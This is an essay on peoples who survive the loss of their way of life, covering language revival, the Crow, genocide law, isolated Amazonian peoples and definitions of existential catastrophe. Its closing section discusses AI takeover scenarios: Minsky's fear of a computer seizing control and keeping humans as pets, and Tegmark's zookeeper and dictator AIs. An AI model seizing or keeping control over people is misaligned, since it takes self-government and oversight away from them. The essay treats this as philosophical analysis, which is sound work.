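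In *Zombie Linguistics* (2012), the anthropologist Bernard Perley criticizes the idea that experts are "saving" a language, as the media report, when they rush to record its last speakers. He calls the recordings "zombie voices", neither dead nor alive, because a machine can replay them but they belong to no conversation. *Documenting the Unexpected*, his essay on the Eastern Algonquian languages, which include Wampanoag, cites a 1970 survey that listed 22 of 29 languages and dialects as extinct. Perley warns that unless colonial attitudes change, the remaining Native American languages will exist only in documents of colonial oppression.

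Perley is right that a recording does not save a language. But the Miami and Wampanoag revivals used documents that missionaries had produced to convert people, so a record can help a community even if its makers had other aims. His criticism is strongest when recording takes money and attention away from speakers who still want to teach their children.

### Who controls the archive

A community needs access to an archive of its language, and it may also want to keep others out. UNESCO reports that speakers increasingly demand a veto over research and a say in how linguists share the results. One reason, according to Himmelmann, is that some societies allow only certain people to learn certain stories or rituals, so a public recording can undermine the custom it was meant to preserve. In such cases, he thinks it may be better not to record at all.

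Language technology raises the same question of control. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days and used it to train software that transcribes Māori. It has kept control of the recordings instead of giving them to large technology companies. Such software could ease the transcription bottleneck, but it has to be trained on existing transcripts, so it helps least when a language has few of them and no speakers left to make more. A program could also produce new sentences in a dormant language, but no native speaker could correct its mistakes.

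### What to record and whom to help

Records of a language are worth having even if nobody ever speaks it again. Scholars still learn about ancient law and how languages change from Hittite tablets, though no people is waiting to take up the language. According to UNESCO, a language may also hold knowledge of plants, animals and places that its speakers' neighbours never had. But a record can help revive a language only if some group wants the language and has the time, money and freedom to use it. The Russian outlet News.ru, summarising an article in *The Guardian*, links the survival of local languages in Wales and New Zealand to cultural or political autonomy.

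When only a few elderly speakers remain, recording them is urgent because nobody can do it after they die. Even then, the best use of their time may be to teach while someone records the lessons. But the University of Amsterdam reports that children are still learning some 950 endangered languages, though the share of children who do is shrinking. For those languages, funding a preschool or a teacher's salary may do more than making another hundred hours of recordings.

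## Peoples who survive the loss of their way of life

A people can lose its way of life while its members live on. The Crow, or Apsáalooke, lived in what is now Montana and Wyoming by hunting buffalo and defending their hunting grounds against neighbours such as the Lakota. By the mid-1880s commercial hunters had destroyed the herds, and the US government had moved the Crow onto a reservation and stopped them from going to war. Near the end of his life, their last great chief, Plenty Coups (1848–1932), described the change to the writer Frank Linderman. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he said that his people lost heart when the buffalo went away and never recovered their spirits, and that "after this nothing happened."

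### Plenty Coups and the coup-stick

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was telling the literal truth. Plenty Coups farmed on the reservation and travelled to Washington several times to defend Crow land, so he cannot have meant that his life was empty of events.

Lear's answer depends on what makes something count as a particular act. A Crow warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground in battle marked a line from which he would not retreat. He could also "count coup" by striking an armed enemy with the stick, and later recite the deed before witnesses. These acts made sense only where there were enemies to face, land to hold and a community that honoured bravery. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as planting a coup-stick.

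Lear compares two people who cannot order a buffalo burger. One is in a restaurant that has run out of buffalo. The other lives after people have given up restaurants, so nothing she says could count as ordering. The Crow were in the second position. They had organised everything from cooking to raising children around hunting and war, so the loss affected far more than warfare. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

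Lear finds a response to this loss in a dream Plenty Coups had when he was about nine. In it, the buffalo vanished and spotted animals like cattle took their place. Then a storm flattened a forest and left one tree, the home of a chickadee, a small bird that listens to others and learns from them. The tribe's elders concluded that white people would take over the country and that the Crow should survive by listening and learning. The Crow sided with the United States against the Lakota, and Plenty Coups later urged young people to get an education. Lear calls this "radical hope" because the Crow trusted that they could live well again before they had any idea what living well would then mean.

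In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Hubert Dreyfus (2009) objects that Lear confuses a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. Someone whose lover has died still understands the love and longs to have it back, while someone who has fallen out of love may no longer see what the attraction was. Both of Lear's customers are like the bereaved lover, since either could still miss buffalo burgers. Plenty Coups's grief suggests that the old life still made sense to him too.

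Later Crow history supports Dreyfus. Joseph Medicine Crow grew up on the reservation, where his grandfather taught him the skills of a warrior. As an American soldier in Germany in 1945, he touched an enemy, took an enemy's weapon, led a successful war party and drove off horses belonging to SS officers. In *Counting Coup* (2006), he recalls telling Crow elders about this after the war and learning that he had completed the four deeds required of a war chief. The elders could still apply the old standards some sixty years after the last intertribal battles. But completing the four deeds did not bring back a society organised around them, and that larger loss is Lear's main subject.

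The Crow kept their clans, and many kept their language. They gave up their Sun Dance in about 1875 but learned the ceremony again from the Shoshone in 1941. The New York Review of Books therefore goes too far when it summarises their case by saying that the people survive "but their culture is gone". Lear hopes for a "new Crow poet" who would draw on the past to create new ways of being Crow, without nostalgia or imitation.

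### Social death and the law of genocide

Claudia Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, describes a different loss, which she calls social death. It is the loss of "social vitality", her term for the relationships, within and between generations, that give people an identity and give meaning to their choices. The sociologist Orlando Patterson had used "social death" to describe the condition of slaves, whose owners cut them off from their kin and ancestors. Card argues that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murder, and that people can commit genocide without killing, for instance by sterilising members of a group or taking away their children.

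On this account, a tradition can survive while people who used to live by it are socially dead. The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism, because its central traditions endured. Card replied that many survivors had lost their families, villages and synagogues, and with them any setting for practising those traditions. People who can no longer practise their way of life have "only the memory" of social vitality. Recordings of a language fall short for a similar reason, because nobody can hold a conversation with them.

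The Crow who stayed with their families lost the hunting and warfare that had given their lives a purpose, but kept many of the relationships Card has in mind. A Crow child whom officials sent to a distant boarding school could lose those relationships even if the ceremonies continued at home.

Card's account has more difficulty with children who settle happily among another people. She points out that their parents are still harmed and that many such children never settle. But if all their descendants flourish a century later, none of them is socially dead, even though the original people no longer exists. Anyone who thinks something has still been lost has to appeal to the wrong done to earlier generations or to the value of the people itself. Defenders of species face the same choice when no individual animal has suffered.

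Raphael Lemkin, the Polish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, meant it to cover more than killing. He described a coordinated attack on the foundations of a group's life, including its political institutions, language, religion and economy. Early drafts of the UN Genocide Convention included a clause on cultural genocide, which covered acts such as banning a group's language and destroying its libraries.

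In October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16 to leave the clause out. Opponents argued that it was too vague and that the protection of minorities belonged in human rights law. Denmark's delegate thought that putting the closing of libraries in the same treaty as gas chambers showed no sense of proportion. Some governments also had their own policies to protect. Brazil's delegate worried that minorities might use the clause to resist assimilation in new countries.

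The Convention's final definition requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Four of its five acts concern killing, serious harm, deadly living conditions and the prevention of births. The fifth is forcibly transferring a group's children to another group, which can end a people without killing anyone. Banning a people's language and religion is therefore not, by itself, genocide under the Convention. Card considers the term "cultural genocide" misleading because it implies that some genocides leave culture intact. But lawyers still need a name for the acts the Convention omits.

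### Wards who could govern themselves

The Cherokee had followed something like the chickadee's advice long before the Crow did. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. Georgia still passed laws to abolish their government and take their land, and the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to block those laws.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". But he ruled that they could not bring the case, because they were not a foreign state. He called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He added that the Supreme Court could not redress any wrongs the Cherokee had suffered.

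Guardianship is normally for people who cannot manage their own affairs, and a court can remove a guardian who abuses the role. Marshall had just agreed that the Cherokee could manage their own affairs, and he named no other court that could hear their complaint. This is close to what Pettit means by domination. The following year the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government still expelled most of the Cherokee in 1838, and thousands died.

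Later officials used wardship to justify running daily life on the reservations, including banning ceremonies and sending children to boarding schools. An 1887 law divided much of the reservation land into family plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers, and by 1934 tribal holdings had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The Crow fared better than many tribes, but their land still shrank from about 38 million acres under an 1851 treaty to a little over 2 million today. Whether radical hope succeeded therefore depended a great deal on how much Congress chose to take.

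The American Indian population has since recovered. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 American Indians. In 2020, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 9.7 million gave it alone or with another race. Some of the increase comes from people changing how they describe themselves, but much of it comes from births and longer lives.

Since 1900, tribal self-government has recovered less completely than tribal populations. Many tribes now run their own courts, police and schools, especially since a 1975 law let them take over federal programmes. But Congress can still override tribal governments, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that tribes could not try non-Indians for crimes on their reservations. Congress has since restored that power for some offences, including domestic violence, but not for others, such as robbery.

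The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) treats self-government as a right of its own. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination, which lets peoples freely decide their political status and pursue their own development. Article 4 adds a right to autonomy in internal and local affairs, and Article 8 protects against forced assimilation and the destruction of one's culture. But Article 46 rules out using the Declaration to break up existing states. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against it, though all four later endorsed it.

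### The reservation as home

Indigenous writers have described reservations both as places of confinement and as the reason their peoples still exist. David Treuer, an Ojibwe writer from the Leech Lake Reservation in Minnesota, reports poverty and violence there in *Rez Life* (2012), but also writes that people love their reservations. In *The Heartbeat of Wounded Knee* (2019), he rejects histories that end with the massacre of Lakota people in 1890 and treat what followed as only an aftermath. Reservations gave people a place to live among relatives and keep up ceremonies, sometimes in secret. They also gave them land and treaties they could later defend in court.

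The Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor uses the word "survivance" for the active presence that Native people continue through stories, refusing the role of victim. By this standard, a people needs more than living members to have survived. Not every change since 1890 is a loss, either, since people who fought legal cases or started tribal colleges were acting as members of their people.

People made homes on the land the government had left them, often after losing much better land. Their achievements there do not justify the loss or make confinement a benefit. But Plenty Coups spent decades defending the Crow reservation, although a reader who knew only Lear's account of the collapse might expect most Crow to want to leave it.

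### Isolated peoples in Brazil and Peru

Some peoples have kept outsiders away altogether. AIDESEP, Peru's national organisation of Amazonian Indigenous peoples, defines peoples in isolation as those who have no continuing relations with national society, or have broken them off, as a way of exercising self-determination (see its booklet *PIACI*, 2026). Many know a good deal about their neighbours. An anthropologist at the campaign group Survival International told Superinteressante, in *Os últimos povos isolados*, that they hear people and see aircraft, and that many withdrew after violent encounters.

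Nobody knows exactly how many isolated peoples there are. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has 114 records of isolated groups. It has confirmed 29, is studying 25 and is still checking 60. Survival International counts 124 groups in Brazil and 196 in ten countries, according to Reuters' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026).

Contact with outsiders can kill isolated people quickly because they have little immunity to common infections. In Peru, 46% of the Nahua died of outside diseases after missionaries, loggers and oil companies forced contact on them in the 1980s, according to AIDESEP's *Marco normativo sobre pueblos indígenas en situación de aislamiento y contacto inicial* (2026). An isolated people can lose its population, its way of life and its independence at the same time.

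Protection consists mostly of keeping other people out. Funai monitors the territories from a distance and does not seek contact. This is an unusual form of survival on a reservation, because the state sets the boundary but does not govern the people inside. They still depend on the state they avoid to keep loggers away.

That state can be slow or reverse its decisions. By May 2026 Funai had begun marking out the land of the Kawahiva in Mato Grosso, but the boundaries still needed the president's approval, according to Brasil 247 (2026). Silvano Chue, acting president of Mato Grosso's federation of Indigenous peoples, welcomed the step in Survival International's *Kawahiva land demarcation, 2026* (2026) but said the true owners of the land should not have to endure "such a long and painful wait". Agência Brasil (2025) reports that 80% of 55 isolated groups, confirmed or under study, are surrounded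 by areas under review for mining rare earths and other critical minerals.

Peru's Ministry of Culture leads the creation of reserves for isolated peoples. The law allows about two years to create one, but officials do not meet this deadline, according to AIDESEP's *Protección territorial de los PIACI* (2026). In 2016 a government study recommended enlarging the reserve of the Mashco Piro, one of the largest isolated peoples. AP's *Peru's move to reconsider protections for uncontacted Mashco Piro raises fears* reports that in November 2026 a government commission decided to revisit the study, a move that could let logging continue in the disputed area. At least two loggers died there in clashes with the Mashco Piro in 2024.

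The Mashco Piro cannot challenge the decision themselves without giving up their isolation. FENAMAD, a regional Indigenous organisation, and an environmental legal group have taken their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. This gives them some protection that does not depend on the ministry's goodwill, though others have to judge what the Mashco Piro want.

The wishes of isolated peoples are not always clear. In November 2026 about 20 isolated Awá approached people in the Brazilian state of Maranhão and asked for food, according to Survival International. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, prepared to limit the risk of disease and repeated that it was not seeking contact. If self-determination justifies isolation, it also allows a people to end it. But Survival International suspects that intruders had driven the Awá to ask, and a request made in hunger is weak evidence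 that they want lasting contact. Guarding the land and having medical teams ready leaves the Awá free to choose either isolation or contact.

### Keeping a culture or keeping the power to change it

A government might guard an isolated people because they have a right to run their own lives, or because it wants a rare way of life to continue. Both reasons justify the same patrols, but they support different responses when some members of the group ask for medicine, steel tools or a school.

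Philosophers have argued about this choice mainly as it applies to minorities in modern states. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Charles Taylor defends Quebec's efforts to keep French alive. Quebec's language law barred French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, though Canadian English speakers could do so. Taylor argues that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community" in future generations, beyond making French available to people who want it. He thinks a liberal state may pursue that goal if it protects basic rights, such as free speech, and respects people who do not share it.

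In his contribution to *Multiculturalism* (1994), Jürgen Habermas objects that this treats a culture as a species, and he rejects "preservation of species by administrative means". Unlike a species, a tradition lasts only if each new generation finds reasons to continue it. If the state guarantees its survival, young people lose the freedom to reject it, and with it the chance to make the tradition their own. Habermas (1995), in *Multiculturalism and the Liberal State*, concludes that law can make cultural continuity possible but cannot secure it.

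Jeremy Waldron argued in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people need cultural materials to make sense of their lives, but can take them from many places and do not need one intact culture. He added that preserving a culture often means picking a favoured snapshot of it and insisting that it stay that way. His later *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* criticises attempts to revive tribal solidarity among people who already know other customs as futile and inauthentic.

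Waldron's argument is a sound objection to enforced cultural purity, but it doesn't explain why the Crow should have had to accept whatever mixture the US government left them. Unlike a novelist who borrows from several cultures, a child in a boarding school that forbids her language doesn't choose what to borrow.

Will Kymlicka, who co-wrote *Zoopolis*, starts from individual freedom and reaches a conclusion nearer to Taylor's. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that a culture gives people the options they choose from, so a minority may need land rights or self-government to stop the majority's decisions from destroying its culture. But he distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any given time. Members may change its religion or economy, and the state has no reason to stop them.

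Habermas and Taylor also differ little in practice. Habermas thinks that individual rights to cultural membership would justify almost all the policies Taylor wants, and that Indigenous peoples have extra claims because the majority took their country. They still disagree about whether a state may aim to produce future French speakers. Taylor has a good reply, since every state already shapes future citizens through its choice of school language. Habermas concedes that such choices are unavoidable and never culturally neutral. So a majority can maintain its culture through ordinary schooling, while a minority has to ask for a special law.

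Courts can also err by protecting only a culture's old practices. In *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō people, had an Aboriginal right to sell ten salmon. The court protected only practices that had been integral to a people's distinctive culture before Europeans arrived, and found that selling fish in this way had not been. Its test allows old practices to take modern forms, but gives a people no right to a wholly new trade, however important that trade has become to them, whereas European Canadians do not have to show that their ancestors practised a trade.

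Giving a people control over its future avoids this problem. The Crow could take up a Shoshone ceremony, and a formerly isolated people could accept vaccines and refuse missionaries. In *Custer Died for Your Sins* (1969), the Standing Rock Sioux writer Vine Deloria Jr. asked for "a cultural leave-us-alone agreement, in spirit and in fact". Such an agreement would still need land, money and enforceable rights, since a people without them may have to give up its customs to feed itself.

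It would also leave open who decides within the group. Kymlicka supports protecting groups against outside pressure but opposes letting them restrict their members' basic liberties, and Habermas insists that each generation must be free to leave. Outsiders who enforce those limits are again interfering with self-government, and the Cherokee and the Crow had good reason to distrust guardians who claimed to act for their benefit. Guaranteeing members a right to leave, with somewhere safe to go, requires less interference than supervising how a people lives. But it helps only those willing to leave, and a woman who wants to stay and change her people's rules still has to persuade the others.

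## Existential catastrophe without extinction

The Crow live on a reservation and the Mashco Piro in a guarded forest, but billions of other people live outside. All of humanity could also end up inside a boundary set by a more powerful party. Philosophers who study the long-term future class some such outcomes, along with extinction, as existential catastrophes, even if everyone inside survives.

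### Three definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To explain how something could be this bad without killing anyone, he gave the examples of life imprisonment for one person and permanent enslavement for a group.

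*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risk to include both premature extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would still count. He sorts existential risks into four classes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable level.

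| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value, and cannot put this right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
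| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A hostile alien civilisation conquers it |

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes this as getting locked into one of three kinds of bad future. The world may have no people (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). According to an entry on the EA Forum, he also divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them, and calls the last group desired dystopias. A reserve of contented humans would belong in that group.

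Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had earlier proposed a third definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They wanted to solve a problem with Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something people have the same reasons to prevent. If it is one, and people later escape, the loss was not permanent.

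All three definitions concern humanity as a whole, and Bostrom classes genocide as a local disaster. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human, which permanently limits what humanity can be. The objection is right if humanity's potential includes the variety of its peoples. The end of one people would then be a permanent loss of the same kind as an existential catastrophe, though smaller.

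### "Potential" and "permanent"

Most of the disagreement comes from the word "potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings:

- the value of the best future that is still possible
- the expected value of the future, given how people are likely to behave
- the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it

She rejects the first because even a 1% chance of overthrowing a world dictatorship would keep the best future possible, so humanity would count as having lost no potential. She rejects the third because it assumes that humanity will follow the best course, and so excludes many catastrophes that people fear precisely because they do not expect this. The remaining option is expected value, which makes Ord's definition much the same as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

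These meanings give different results for a reserve whose custodian would open the gate to anyone who asked. If the residents are so content that nobody will ever ask, the expected value of their future is the value of life inside. But the best possible future is still available, and they could reach it by following the best course. The third meaning therefore reflects whether people could have a different future if they wanted one, which expected value does not.

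A loss is permanent, in Bostrom's sense, if nobody can feasibly put it right later. People living through such a loss may be unable to tell that it is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow while a resistance movement keeps hoping. She would date the catastrophe to the takeover and treat any later discovery only as evidence that it had already happened. The residents of a reserve could be in the same position, since they could not easily tell whether its boundary might someday move.

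The expected-value definition does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves illustrates this with a hypothetical sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, so the sadist's act would count as an existential catastrophe. She suggests the definition might require permanence to exclude such cases, since the realistic dangers all involve lasting losses.

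### Ten million people for a billion years

Suppose humanity's numbers dwindle peacefully to ten million, and a more powerful party keeps these people on a protected reserve. They are healthy and content, each lives for 100 years, and the arrangement lasts for a billion years, roughly as long as Bostrom expects the Earth to stay habitable. The number of lives is

10,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years / 100 years per life = 10^14.

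The reserve would hold 10^14 lives over a billion years, several hundred times as many people as have ever been born. But Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for the same period, there would be 10^16 lives, so the reserve contains 1% of the lives that Earth could support. If people could also settle other planets, his lower estimate is 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives of 100 years, and the reserve's share falls to a billionth of a billionth.

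Preserving humanity in a permanently limited form is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if the limits drastically reduce what humanity can become. It is permanent stagnation if the limits prevent technological maturity, flawed realisation if humanity reaches maturity with the limits already in place, and subsequent ruination if humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and the limits come later. The people living under the limits don't have to be badly off in any of these cases.

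This fits awkwardly with some of Bostrom's other remarks. In his 2013 diagram of risks, an existential risk must have "crushing" severity, which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and the residents of the contented reserve suffer neither. His example of a flawed realisation that almost everyone would recognise is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused. Much of the agreement he expects may come from the misery, which the reserve lacks.

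Whether keeping humans in a reserve counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on who runs it. Bostrom counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity, so a reserve run by our thriving descendants, or perhaps by an AI that people had built, might be a minor feature of a successful future. Greaves similarly allows that another intelligent and sentient species could replace ours without catastrophe. The residents' own prospects would be the same whether or not their situation counted as a catastrophe.

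The result also changes if someone can lift the limits. Let the 10^16 lives be worth 100 units and life on the reserve 1 unit, and assume for simplicity that humanity would otherwise have been certain of all 100. If the limits have a 10% chance of being lifted soon, the expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 units.

Entering the reserve then reduces the expected value by about 89%. Greaves thinks that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold for a "large fraction", so entering the reserve is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but falls just short at 90%. If the chance of release later disappears, the expected value falls from 10.9 units to 1, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second catastrophe. If the limits are lifted instead, the expected value rises to 100. They call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy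 turn in a fairy tale.

By this calculation, even a very long confinement loses only a small share of future lives if it ends. A million years on the reserve would mean about 10^13 fewer lives, or 0.1% of the total. Bostrom regards a delay of several million years as "brief" in this context.

Whether confinement is a loss also depends on humanity's prospects beforehand. If humanity had faced a 99.5% chance of imminent extinction, its future would have been worth 0.5 units, and a permanent reserve would double that. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. A reserve would then be justified for the same reason as a captive population kept as insurance.

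### The argument that the reserve is a failure

Bostrom's reasoning, applied to the reserve, has four steps:

1. Without the limits, far more people could live, and many could live better, than the reserve allows.
2. A good life adds the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists, and two such lives add twice as much as one.
3. So the permanent reserve forgoes almost all the value that humanity could have achieved.
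4. An outcome that forgoes almost all of that value is a failure on nearly the scale of extinction, even if everyone who lives is content.

Bostrom supports the last step with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between the first and second. Parfit thought it was between the second and third, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might have most of its history still ahead. A permanent reserve removes the chance to rebuild, so it is closer to Parfit's third outcome than to his second.

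One objection is that people who never exist are not harmed. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. A peaceful decline to ten million people need not cause suffering or trauma.

Bostrom argues that even someone who cares only about particular people should care about long-term resources, because advanced technology might let people live for as long as they had the resources to sustain themselves. This argument applies to the first people confined to a reserve, who might otherwise have lived for thousands of years, but it has little force for later residents, most of whom would never have been born without the reserve.

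He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who instead regards humanity's future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. The project includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, and particular cultural traditions. People can fail a project without harming anyone who might have joined it later. But Adams's view gives no reason to want 10^16 lives rather than 10^14, so it supports a complaint about the reserve only if the limits prevent residents from carrying the project further.

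Another objection is to step 2, which assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of lives. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of value, starting from a single life. The reserve's 10^14 lives then have 14/16, or 88%, of the value of 10^16 lives. If only the average quality of life matters, nothing is lost. Both alternatives have problems. The first, for example, gives a person born late in history almost no value, however happy she is. But the 99% loss depends on a way of adding up value that many people would not accept.

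Cremer and Kemp object to the idea of potential itself. They argue that the field's dominant approach assumes a technological ideal, so a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Ord's vaguer definition seems to avoid this, because he wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long period deciding what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential before deciding what it is. They also point out that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why a good future needs farming.

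Bostrom's best answer is that we may be wrong about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open. Technology widens those options, and a civilisation counts as mature if it could quickly build advanced technologies, even if it chooses not to. But he warns that the fastest route may be dangerous if people gain powerful tools before they have the judgement to use them. Uncertainty about what is valuable is a good reason for a society to keep the ability to change its mind, but it does not show that a society has failed if it keeps that ability and chooses to stay small and simple. Cremer and Kemp also note that options can conflict, since some people see slower technological progress as a risk and others see faster progress as one.

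Finally, a small free society may be better than a vast unfree one. Bostrom can largely agree, because he считает a future with huge numbers of very happy minds flawed if it lacks some other crucial ingredient. On his way of adding up value, though, ten million free people are better than a billion unfree people only if an unfree life is worth less than 1% of a free one. Someone who thinks freedom matters too much to trade for greater numbers, as Nussbaum thinks her capabilities do, will reject that calculation. But this objection defends a small society that governs itself, and the residents of the reserve don't govern themselves.

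### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop the concern with lost value by separating humanity's chance of surviving from how well it does if it survives, measured against the best future it could achieve. In their illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the best future's value, so the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. In the permanent reserve, humanity is certain to survive but, by Bostrom's count of lives on Earth, achieves 1% of the best future's value.

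MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. Even a peaceful world of free and happy people might lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or wasting the resources of space.

The figure of 36 depends on the assumed percentages, so the 10% for flourishing needs defending. Someone who thinks value levels off once enough people live well could put flourishing at 90%, which would make the gain from securing survival more than twice the gain from improving the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss such views but think few plausible ones imply that a near-best future is easy to reach. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about Bostrom and Ord also applies here, because people with different values disagree far more about the best future than about extinction.

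Comparing every outcome with the best possible future also makes "catastrophe" an odd word for some of them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that, on Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve something extraordinarily good is itself a catastrophe. They prefer to compare the future's expected value before and after an event. By that measure, a takeover that confines people who had good prospects is still a catastrophe, but a happy world that never comes close to the best one is a missed opportunity.

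### Lost value and lost control

A reserve can be called a failure for two separate reasons. It forgoes value, which is the basis of Bostrom's calculation, and its residents no longer control their own future. Bostrom's comparisons with prison and slavery fit the second reason better, since a prisoner mainly loses the power to decide how to live.

| Case | Value forgone, counting lives on Earth | Control over the future |
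|---|---|---|
| Ten million people on a permanent reserve | 99% | Lost |
| The same reserve, opened after a million years | About 0.1% | Lost for some 40,000 generations |
| Ten million people who choose to stay few and can change their minds | 99%, if they never do | Kept |
| A billion contented people under a custodian who makes every major decision | None | Lost |

The second case is close to harmless in Bostrom's terms, but all those generations would live under someone else's rule. In the fourth case, all 10^16 lives still occur, so someone who counts only value has no reason to object unless self-government is part of what makes a life good.

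The third case is the hardest for Bostrom. He could say that people who keep their options open have lost no potential, but if they are certain never to use those options, the expected value of their future is as low as that of the permanent reserve. Yet it would be odd to call their decision a catastrophe merely because they wanted fewer children than the Earth could support. But each generation has to be free to change the decision. If the first generation destroyed the means of ever leaving, its descendants would live within limits they had not chosen, and Habermas's objection to guaranteeing a culture's survival would apply.

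Bostrom values control mainly because it lets humanity find out what is good and steer towards it. That reason is weaker if the custodian has better judgement than the residents and uses it for their benefit. Pettit's objection to the kindly slave master is not weakened by this, because he objects to the master's power itself, however well the master uses it.

The two reasons also imply different remedies. A custodian who wanted only to recover the lost value could enlarge the reserve to hold a billion people and still decide everything for them. To restore control, the custodian would have to give the ten million an enforceable right to change the limits, and accept their decision even if they chose to leave the boundary where it was.

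## Humans kept by a more powerful AI

People have compared humans under a powerful AI to animals in human care for more than fifty years. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported for *Life* magazine on a wheeled robot in California and on scientists who expected far cleverer machines to follow. One of them, Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence research, feared that a computer running a country's economy or nuclear defences might put its own efficiency above its obligations to people. He told Darrach that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance", and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

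Minsky also explained why people might not switch such a computer off. They would have come to depend on it before it took control, and losing it would be like losing their food supply. Not everything in the article is reliable, however. Darrach also quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which Minsky later said was a misquotation.

Minsky suggested that humans would be lucky to be kept as pets, but he did not discuss whether such a life would be good. A pet may be safe, well fed and loved, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies.

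### Zookeeper, dictator and protector god

The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In three of them, an AI has overwhelming power over living humans. The table draws on Conn's summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017).

| Future | Who lives | How life goes | Do people know about the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | Some humans | They feel like zoo animals and are unhappy about it | Yes |
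| Benevolent dictator | A whole society | The AI enforces strict rules, which most people welcome | Yes |
| Protector god | A whole society | The AI makes people as happy as it can while they still feel in control | Many doubt that it exists |

If only welfare matters, the zookeeper's world is a poor outcome and the other two could be good. Judging them is harder if control matters too.

In the book, most people under the benevolent dictator approve of it. The AI divides the world into sectors for different ways of life, and people can move between them, so they have far more choice than an animal in an enclosure. But they cannot replace the dictator or change its basic rules. Their approval is also weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them if the AI shaped their preferences, the way captivity shaped those of the honeyeaters.

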